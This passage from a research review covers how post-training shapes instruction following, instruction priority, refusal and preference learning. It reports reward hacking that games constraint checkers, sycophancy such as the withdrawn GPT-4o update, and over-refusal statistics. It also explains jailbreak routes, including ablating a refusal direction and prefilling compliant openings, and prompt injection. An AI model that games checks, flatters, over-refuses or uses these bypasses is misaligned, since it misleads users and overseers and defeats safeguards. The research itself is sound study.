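C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses the weights θ and scores at least δ on task T.

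The program can contain a prompt, a small change to the weights, or compressed examples for fine-tuning, so its length gives a common scale for all three ways of adapting a model. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program from scratch but only a short one with a pretrained model.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones that worked, whose lengths set an upper limit on the length of the shortest. They tested three models on mathematics, translation and instruction-following. For some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. They also compared checkpoints from different stages of training. Pretraining made strong performance possible, but reaching it could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, the same performance took a program several orders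 of magnitude shorter.

This fits both LIMA's result and the power laws. Pretraining can put an ability within reach while leaving a lot of work for tuning. But the measure covers only the finished program, not the effort of finding it. A few hundred kilobytes of examples may come from a long search through millions of candidates, so a short program doesn't mean that a developer needs little data.

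Tuning is also more superficial for some behaviours than for others. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) added only the superficial part of an aligned model's tuning to its base model. This was enough for safety and removing toxic language, but the model did worse than the fully aligned one on mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

### Instructions that a program can check

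IFEval draws its checkable constraints from only 25 templates, such as requiring a word to appear at least three times. By 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on it, including some with only 2 billion parameters, well below the size at which FLAN's recipe had stopped working.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had learned the templates. They built IFBench from 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. They attribute the low scores to overfitting, but they also chose constraints that were challenging, so the scores must be low partly because the constraints are hard.

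They then used reinforcement learning to train models on constraints that don't appear in IFBench. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, a program checks which constraints each answer meets, and the answer's reward is the number of checks it passes. Training makes answers that score above the average of the 16 more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has to write an example answer. The table shows what this added to Tülu 3 8B, an open model, after imitation and preference training.

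| Training so far | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Imitation, DPO, then reinforcement learning on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

Each stage in the table adds data and changes the method. In a more controlled test, Pyatkin and colleagues applied DPO and reinforcement learning to the same imitation-trained model, using the same prompts and checkers for both. Reinforcement learning scored 85.8 against DPO's 76.9 on IFEval, but only 28.6 against 25.2 on IFBench, so most of its advantage was on familiar kinds of constraint.

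The comparison also shows a practical limit of learning from fixed answers. To build the DPO pairs, Pyatkin and colleagues needed at least one answer that met every constraint, and collected answers from five other models. These models mostly succeeded on the same easy prompts and failed on the same hard ones. Only 2% of the fully correct answers were to prompts with five constraints, so a model could learn little about the hardest cases from the pairs. Reinforcement learning can use any prompt that has a checker, as long as the model sometimes gets part of it right.

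Training on constraints did carry over to new ones, since the full recipe raised the IFBench score by 19 points. As with FLAN, variety helped, and models generalised better after training on more kinds of constraint and on prompts that combined several of them. The range of numbers used in a constraint also mattered. A model trained to stay under limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on both ranges.

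Scores on IFBench have risen since, as in the long Olmo 3 run described earlier, which reached 68.1 without any new prompts.

### Passing the check without answering the question

A program that checks for five numbers does not check whether the rest of the answer makes sense. In one case of reward hacking, a model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained received a problem about a flower shop's prices and a list of words to include, and it responded by repeating the words over and over.

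Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured how common reward hacking is. They trained five model configurations, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on about 95,000 prompts with checkable constraints. The average IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 44.9. But when a language model graded how well the answers dealt with the underlying request, the average fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Quality fell even on prompts where a model had met the constraints before training.

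Released models show the same pattern. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of Olmo 3 checkpoints, and in each pair the version after reinforcement learning met more constraints but gave worse answers than the version before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.3 for quality on one request. When the researchers added a requirement to include exactly five numbers, it wrote little more than the digits 0 to 4, which passed the check but scored 2.0. A rising IFBench score can therefore overstate how much better a model has become at following instructions.

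Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term in the reward. For a request x, a constraint c and an answer y, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x).

The checker covers only the first factor on the right, which is whether the answer meets the constraint. The second factor is how likely the answer would be as a response to the request alone. Adding a reward for this second factor did not work, because the model learned to write long, repetitive text that was easy to predict.

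Their solution, CALIF, sets limits on this likelihood. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraint and once without it. The likelihoods of these two answers, given the request alone, become the lower and upper limits. During training, an answer that passes at least one check earns a small bonus if its likelihood falls between the limits. An answer above the upper limit earns nothing.

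With the same prompts and checkers, CALIF raised the average IFBench score to 34.6 and kept quality at 4.6. On three other benchmarks, which grade answers against written criteria, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the checks alone did so in 14. Because the two methods differed only in the reward, this is good evidence that the training objective was limiting performance. But CALIF's gain in constraints met was less than half that of training on the checks alone, so it did not remove the conflict between meeting constraints and maintaining quality.

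### When instructions conflict

The model in an AI product usually gets instructions from a system prompt written by the company that runs the product, from the user's requests, and sometimes from web pages or documents it reads. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes following an instruction from deciding which one prevails when they conflict. Deciding correctly matters for security because an attacker can hide a command in a web page, a technique called prompt injection.

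Ordinary examples give little guidance on which instruction to follow when two conflict. If the system prompt asks for short answers and the user asks about the weather, a short answer about the weather satisfies both. A model that always obeys the system prompt would give the same answer as one that always obeys the latest message, so even a million such examples could not teach the difference. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes earlier tests in which performance dropped sharply once instructions conflicted and stating the order of priority in the prompt helped little.

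Developers therefore train on conflicts directly. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's approach, which ranks the sources as system, developer, user and then tool, where "tool" covers web pages and other retrieved content. Let B be the set of responses that are still acceptable, and let C be the set that satisfies the next source in the order. Then

B becomes B ∩ C if any response satisfies both, and otherwise stays as it was.

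A lower-ranked instruction thus counts only when it is compatible with everything above it.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that included a rule from a high-ranking source, such as never revealing a PIN. During training, a second model wrote messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tested them on it and revised them. A program then checked whether the final answer followed the rule. The tasks were easy apart from the conflict, so a failure usually meant GPT-5-Mini had obeyed the wrong source.

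The average score on 16 tests of instruction priority rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Many of these tests used kinds of conflict that were absent from training and that no simple program could grade. Human attackers, who could keep revising their attempts, succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. However, the model's win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and its score on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 86%. An attacking model that trained against the finished system became steadily more successful, so the scores on fixed attacks overstate the system's security.

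The choice of training tasks had a large effect. Some of Guo and colleagues' tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system prompt had said was not secret. When they left these tasks out, the model partly learned to refuse anything that resembled an attack. Its average score for resisting conflicting instructions rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but its score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

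Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* that existing training sets, including OpenAI's, had conflicts involving a constraint, such as a length limit, but none between two complete tasks. They made 9,544 conflicts of the second kind from 99 simple text operations. In one, the system prompt contains an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user asks the model to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. The correct response is to wrap the user's request in the tags without carrying it out.

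Few people would ever ask for this, but the training carried over to realistic tasks. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues measured performance under conflict as a percentage of performance without it. Training on the new examples raised that percentage by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B, on tests that included instructions hidden in retrieved content and conflicts in six languages. Adding the new examples to 6,306 older ones raised it by 18.0 and 10.5 points more than the older ones alone did, but the combined set was two and a half times as large. Training with 9,544 more examples of the older kinds instead would show how much of that gain came from the new type of conflict and how much from volume.

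## Refusal: how few examples install it and what sets its boundary

Refusal training should teach a model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones that look similar. In the signal detection terms from the first section, a few hundred examples are enough to lower c, the threshold for refusing. Raising d′, which measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart, depends much more on which examples a developer chooses and what the model learns from them.

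### Early experiments on the amount of safety data

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of open models, describes an early test of how the amount of safety data affects a model's answers. Meta fine-tuned six copies of the pretrained model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. Reward models then scored the answers. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed flat, perhaps because there was already so much helpfulness data.

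These averages don't show that the model also refused more harmless prompts as the safety data increased, both ordinary ones and ones that looked dangerous. With all the safety data, it refused only about 0.05% of the ordinary prompts, but a much higher share of the 210 that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. In one example, a user asked for jokes for a comedy roast. The copies trained on up to 10% of the safety data wrote them. The copy trained on 25% refused but then offered a few milder jokes, and the copy trained on 50% wrote none.

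Even the 1% step added about 1,000 examples, so this experiment could not show how few are enough. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested smaller numbers in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They took 2,000 hostile questions from an Anthropic dataset and had GPT-3.5 write safe answers, most of which were refusals. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and fine-tuned two LLaMA models and a Falcon model on each mix. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the mix, made the models substantially safer without making them much less capable on standard benchmarks. Models trained on too many safety examples began to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds.

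The pattern holds for newer models. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the recipe with 1,000 safety examples and 20,000 ordinary instructions. Llama 3 8B then responded safely to 93% of harmful prompts but answered only 59% of the harmless ones in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 95% and 34%.

Bianchi and colleagues' training data had no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Some later training sets include them, and more researchers now report over-refusal alongside safety. Developers also adjust the mix of training data for each model. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that its 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter models to reach similar safety.

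### Why little data is enough, and why the result is brittle

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal depends on a surprisingly simple mechanism. At each layer, a model represents a prompt as long lists of numbers, called activations. Arditi and colleagues averaged these over harmful prompts and over harmless ones and took the difference. If r is this difference scaled to length one, then

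x′ = x − (x · r) r

removes its contribution from an activation x. When they did this throughout the network, 13 open chat models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the direction instead, the models refused harmless ones.

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, similarly moved the refusal rate from 0% to 100% by varying the strength of a refusal direction, using survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. On 29 sensitive questions, the probabilities that models gave to each possible answer when refusing matched human survey results slightly better than the answers they gave freely (0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is perfect agreement). The average difference did not hold on a wider set of 222 questions. Still, refusal training does not seem to have erased the models' cultural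 knowledge. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model refused 9% of the sensitive questions after imitation training, 19% after preference training and 36% after reinforcement learning, but the answers it did give became no less accurate.

If refusal works like this, a few hundred examples may be enough because the pretrained model can already recognise harmful content and write a refusal, and training only has to connect the two.

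The connection is also shallow. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. A model usually continues as it began, refusing after "I cannot" and helping after "Sure, here is", so an attacker who can supply the opening words can get round the training. When Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried this on a released Llama 2 chat model in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, it worked on 62% of the harmful prompts in one benchmark.

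Qi and colleagues' remedy is to train on answers that start by complying and then turn into refusals. When Xue and colleagues used a version of this with ordinary instructions as the harmless data, the attack's success rate fell to 3%, but the share of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts that the model refused rose from 5% to nearly all. Refusal that resists attack also may not survive further training, and fine-tuning on even a few harmful examples can undo it.

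### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Lu and colleagues explain over-refusal through the way that training on one prompt affects another. When a model learns to refuse a harmful prompt x, its probability of refusing a different prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to their similarity:

change in P(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x).

Here K measures how much weight changes that affect one prompt also affect the other. Lu and colleagues found that K was high between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes, and stayed high throughout ordinary safety training. Each new refusal example therefore raises the refusal rate on both kinds of prompt, which is why more examples of this kind increase d′ so little.

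Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, show the same effect with single words. They started with 256 harmful requests whose answers explained what was wrong without openly refusing, then added a refusal sentence to the roughly 51 answers whose requests contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the trained model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, down from 88%. For three of the other four test words, the rate barely changed.

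In their main experiment, Kim and Kim split each refusal into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a reason, then trained models on one part or both, using the same harmful requests each time. The table shows how many of the harmless XSTest requests that resemble harmful ones were answered by Llama 3.1 8B.

| Safety examples | Statement only | Statement and reason | Reason only |
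|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% |

With eight times as many bare refusal statements, the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell by two thirds. With eight times as much data containing only reasons, the share hardly changed. None of the versions complied with more than 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard safety test. Three other models also answered fewer harmless requests when trained on more bare statements. Their shares fell somewhat with more reasons alone too, from 65% to 54% for Qwen2.5-7B, but reasons alone remained clearly better at every size.

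A one-sentence explanation worked about as well as a full one, so the length of the answers does not explain the difference. Part of the problem is that the refusals all begin in much the same way. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase has nothing to do with safety. Replacing the original refusal wording with 15 different statements raised the share from 39% to 55%. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding about opening tokens, since a model can produce a fixed opening without processing much of the request.

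The content of the reason also matters. When the reasons named the requested action, such as counterfeiting money, the model answered 80% of the look-alikes, compared with 66% when they only mentioned "this kind of behavior". But naming the action also made the model comply with slightly more harmful requests, 5% compared with 2% on one test.

### Examples from both sides of the boundary

Harmful requests contain harmless material. A request for help making a fake testimonial video, for example, includes a request for help making a video. A model that learns to refuse the whole request may also refuse the harmless part when it appears alone. Xue and colleagues call such parts refusal triggers. To extract these triggers, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep everything else. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request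 to open the cabinet legally. After safety training that included ordinary instructions, a Llama 3 model refused 71% of these rewritten requests.

They then replaced about 22,000 Alpaca instructions with 248 of the rewritten requests as the harmless training examples. With the Alpaca instructions, the model refused 96% of school mathematics problems and 99.9% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. With the 248 matched examples, it refused 1% of the mathematics problems and 59% of the OR-Bench prompts. But the model also became somewhat less safe, as the success rate of harmful requests on one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

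The much smaller set did so much better that volume cannot explain the difference. A further test suggests that similarity to the harmful requests is the reason. When Xue and colleagues rewrote the matched examples to be less like those requests, refusals of everyday chat prompts rose from 21% to as much as 60%. But the size of the gain may be specific to their setup. Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with a similar amount of Alpaca data, and it refused 41% of OR-Bench rather than nearly all of it. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by keyword. Even with the matched examples, over-refusal stayed well above the model's 17% before safety training.

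An experiment on political persuasion shows how misleading a safety score can be without this second measurement. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They instructed the model to write its own refusals, had a second model check them, and retried the failures with stronger instructions, producing about 40,000 examples.

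After training, the model refused 85% of the target requests, up from 9%. Its rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although all the harmful training prompts were political. But it also refused 74% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 2%, so much of the apparent gain in general safety may have come from refusing more requests of every kind.

In a separate run, López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless requests, each written as the counterpart of a harmful one on the same topic. On new pairs, refusals of the harmless requests fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, and refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. These figures give a d′ of about 1.8 before and 2.9 after, so the model became better at telling the requests apart as well as more likely to answer. Both the added data and the training objective contributed, because training on the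 harmless examples kept the model's predictions close to those of the original model instead of having it imitate fixed answers.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, built a small set of 1,200 harmful requests and an equal number of harmless ones. They chose the harmful requests using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which respond to recognisable topics such as biological weapons. They treated a feature as relevant to safety if it was active more often on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones. Then they repeatedly picked the prompt that added the most new safety features per word. One model rewrote the harmless requests until a safety classifier flagged them, and another checked that they were still harmless.

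They compared this set with two larger collections, WildJailbreak, which contains both kinds of request, and TRIDENT-Core, which contains only harmful ones. The table gives averages over several tests for a Llama 3.1 8B model that had no earlier safety training. F1 combines the two percentages and is low if either is low.

| Training set | Examples | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless look-alikes answered | F1 |
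|---|---|---|---|---|
| New set, both halves | 2,400 | 95.6% | 72.3% | 82.3 |
| Harmful requests only, same method | 2,400 | 97.9% | 43.5% | 60.3 |
| Harmless look-alikes only, same method | 2,400 | 72.6% | 81.9% | 77.0 |
| WildJailbreak, random sample | 2,400 | 82.3% | 63.2% | 71.5 |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 89.3% | 71.5% | 79.4 |
| TRIDENT-Core, random sample | 2,400 | 96.9% | 52.2% | 67.8 |
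| TRIDENT-Core, all | 26,000 | 97.5% | 49.3% | 65.5 |

More data helped when it covered both sides. Using all of WildJailbreak instead of a random sample improved both percentages, but it took about 109 times as many examples and still fell short of the new set's F1. Using all of TRIDENT-Core made the model slightly safer and more prone to over-refusal. A second model, Qwen3.5-9B, changed in the same directions in both cases.

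The choice of features accounts for only part of the new set's advantage. Li and colleagues separately tested selecting 1,200 harmful requests from a single collection, either at random or by features. Compared with random selection, selecting by features cut unsafe answers from 24% to 17% on one set of jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) and from 20% to 10% on another, but by less than two points on plainly harmful requests. Mixing in the harmless look-alikes, while keeping the total number of examples the same, had a larger effect: the share of look-alikes answered rose by 29 points.

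### Safety data that reduces safety

More safety data can even make a model less safe. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned chat models on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation. Such training can weaken refusal, so a common precaution is to mix in safety data. The researchers added one safety example for every hundred task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 in total, from one of two public collections. The table shows the average rate of unsafe answers from Llama 3 8B.

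| Safety examples added | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Random | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Refusals of harmful requests, balanced by topic | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| Refusals of harmful requests, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 4.3% |

Random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled the rate of unsafe answers, while the same number from Aegis cut it by more than half. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to noisy examples. BeaverTails contains answers that people labelled safe or unsafe, so a random draw probably includes some that comply with harmful requests. Keeping only refusals removed most of the increase, but the model was still less safe than with no safety data.

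DataRx looks for examples that teach the model something it doesn't already do. It takes 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers and averages the model's activations for each group. For any answer d with activation h(d), the score

s(d) = cos(h(d), C_refuse) − cos(h(d), C_comply)

shows whether the answer is closer to the average refusal or to the average harmful answer. DataRx then subtracts the score of the model's own response from the score of the example answer, averages over layers, and keeps the examples with the largest difference. These tend to be requests that the model would currently fulfil.

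A good dataset can also give poor results if the wrong examples are chosen from it. Selecting the longest answers from Aegis raised the rate of unsafe answers to 53.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that long answers add many tokens without strengthening the refusal signal, because refusal depends so much on the opening. When better selection improved safety, it generally also increased over-refusal on XSTest.

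### Changing what the model learns from a request

Most of the improvements so far have come from changing the examples. Lu and colleagues instead changed the training objective to reduce K, the similarity that spreads refusal to harmless requests. Before ordinary refusal training, they trained the model to give different activations to 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless look-alikes. They used contrastive learning, which rewards the model for separating the two groups and doesn't require example answers.

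For comparison, they used the same 250 look-alikes as extra examples with helpful answers. On OR-Bench, this left the share of harmless prompts that Llama 3 8B answered at 59%, while contrastive learning raised it to 85%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 34% to 53% with the extra examples and to 71% with contrastive learning. Safety stayed within two points of the original recipe in each case. The contrastive stage also used 500 additional harmful prompts, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the objective. Contrastive learning also lowered Llama 3's score on a difficult science test from 56% to 51%.

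Another approach has the model reason about a request before deciding whether to refuse. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on safety data and varied the share of examples that included this reasoning from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. False refusals fell consistently as the share rose, with no loss of safety or general performance. Within model families, larger models benefited more. Since the amount of safety data stayed the same, the improvement came from the content of the answers.

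OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues described in 2024, gives this reasoning a written policy to work from. A model receives a prompt together with the relevant safety rules and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model, which also has the rules, filters the results. OpenAI then fine-tunes on the examples that pass, with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the model must learn them and recall which ones apply. During later reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the rules scores the answers. OpenAI used this method for its o-series reasoning models and reported that it both increased resistance to jailbreaks and reduced over-refusal, the combination that a higher d′ would produce. The method changes the data, the objective and the oversight together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

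Both approaches still leave the model to decide whether a request is acceptable. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that this is often the wrong decision to train. Some questions in biology or computer security have a harmless general answer, but detailed instructions could help an attacker, and the prompt may not show what the user intends. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 by judging the safety of its answers instead. An answer that breaks the safety policy loses reward, and more serious violations lose more. Among safe answers, more helpful ones earn more, and a refusal can earn reward by offering useful alternatives.

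OpenAI compared safe completions with refusal training in released models and controlled experiments. Safe completions made the models substantially more helpful and improved safety, especially on questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The remaining failures were also less severe. Meta had already used part of this idea for Llama 2, when it asked the people writing safety examples to explain the risks and then give further information where possible. OpenAI instead built the idea into the reward, so the model could learn from its own attempts how much it could safely say.

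Partial answers are harder to score with the tests in this section. A keyword search may count a useful answer as a refusal because it begins with an apology, and Kim and Kim's judge counted partial refusals of harmless requests as failures. A test of models that give safe partial answers has to measure how much harm an answer could do and how much it helps, because the refusal rate no longer measures either.

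## Preference feedback: what more ratings improve and what they do not

Most requests to a language model have no checker and no single right answer, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer. More ratings average out the raters' random mistakes but not a preference they share. Training can turn a slight shared preference into a strong habit in the model.

### From comparisons to a trained model

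To build a reward model, a developer replaces a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward r, and trains the result on raters' picks between two answers, A and B, to a prompt x. The standard formula comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))).

When two responses have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a rater picks either one is 50%. With a reward gap of 1, the probability that the rater picks the higher-reward response is 73%, and with a gap of 2 it is 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

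The usual objective for the reinforcement learning that follows is

average reward − β × KL,

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before this stage, and β sets the penalty for moving. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler option that leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model itself.

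Suppose that raters prefer a flattering wrong answer to a plain correct one in 55% of pairs. The reward gap that fits these picks best is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, in favour of the wrong answer. With n comparisons, the standard error of the gap is

1 / √(n × 0.55 × 0.45),

which is 0.20 for 100 comparisons and 0.02 for 10,000. With 100 comparisons, the correct answer still has roughly a one in seven chance of coming out ahead by luck. With 10,000 it has practically none. The extra ratings have made the reward model more certain of the wrong answer.

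Reinforcement learning then enlarges the effect. Maximising the objective above multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(gap/β). With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so a model that used to give the two answers equally often now gives the flattering one 88% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, more ratings would have helped if 55% of picks had favoured the correct answer. More ratings reduce the error from random disagreement among raters but not the error from a shared bias, which is part of the learning curve's floor. A real reward model learns features that predict picks across many prompts rather than estimating each pair separately, so if agreeing with the user is one of those features, the bias can spread to questions that no rater saw.

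### Whether real raters prefer flattery

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these labels correctly predicted the preferred answer in 71.3% of unseen comparisons, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, although truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so the 55% in the example is realistic.

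Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and used them to test the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgements. The model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also mostly chose the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. More ratings of this kind would therefore help most where raters can already recognise the truth.

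The effect on trained models was mixed. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed. Best-of-n sampling with the Claude 2 reward model reduced some forms. Sharma and colleagues reduced them more with the same reward model, and without new ratings, by putting a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation.

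Agreement is sometimes appropriate, since many users are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement. A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how often the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

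| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | real users voting on a public site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Most of the preference for agreement in hh-rlhf looks harmless on this evidence. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims does not look harmless, and its sign is opposite to that of the Community Alignment figure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that if most users in a dataset are right, a model may learn to agree in general even when raters reward agreement for good reasons. They did not train models on the three datasets, so they could not measure how large this effect is.

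Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write two versions of grading criteria for each, one emphasising the value and the other its opposite. They then trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a judge's scores under these criteria. In all 20 cases, emphasising the value led to more inappropriate agreement than emphasising its opposite. The average difference grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, as more optimisation amplified a small bias in the criteria. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

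### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

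OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

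The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. A larger trial would probably have produced the same result with more confidence, since it would still have measured whether users liked the model. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when trial results look good.

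This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and the company published no experiment that isolates the thumbs data from the other changes. The account still shows that adding a large new source of real user ratings can make a model worse if they displace a better signal.

### Optimising too far against a reward model

Even if raters had no bias, a reward model would still make mistakes, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against a small reward model and checked how the gold model scored them.

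The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

R(d) = d (α − β′ d),

where d is the square root of the KL, α sets the initial gain and β′ the rate at which the gain erodes. (This β′ is unrelated to the penalty β above.) The curve peaks at d = α / 2β′, where the gold score is α² / 4β′. For reinforcement learning, log d takes the place of the d inside the brackets. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

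They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers are usually better in its training data, for example, it may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Larger reward models lowered β′, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and delayed the decline. Reward models of every size did little better than chance below about 2,000 comparisons, and all of them improved with more data above that. Four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one, while a single pass over four times as many did substantially better, so the benefit came from the new data rather than extra training.

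The timing of ratings matters as well as their number. A developer can pause reinforcement learning partway through, collect new comparisons of the model's current answers and train a new reward model. The new comparisons cover answers that the model has started to write and that the original comparisons missed. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that training in k such rounds adds β′ d log k to the final gold score.

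Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. They treat optimisation as picking the best of many possible answers, whose true rewards follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that

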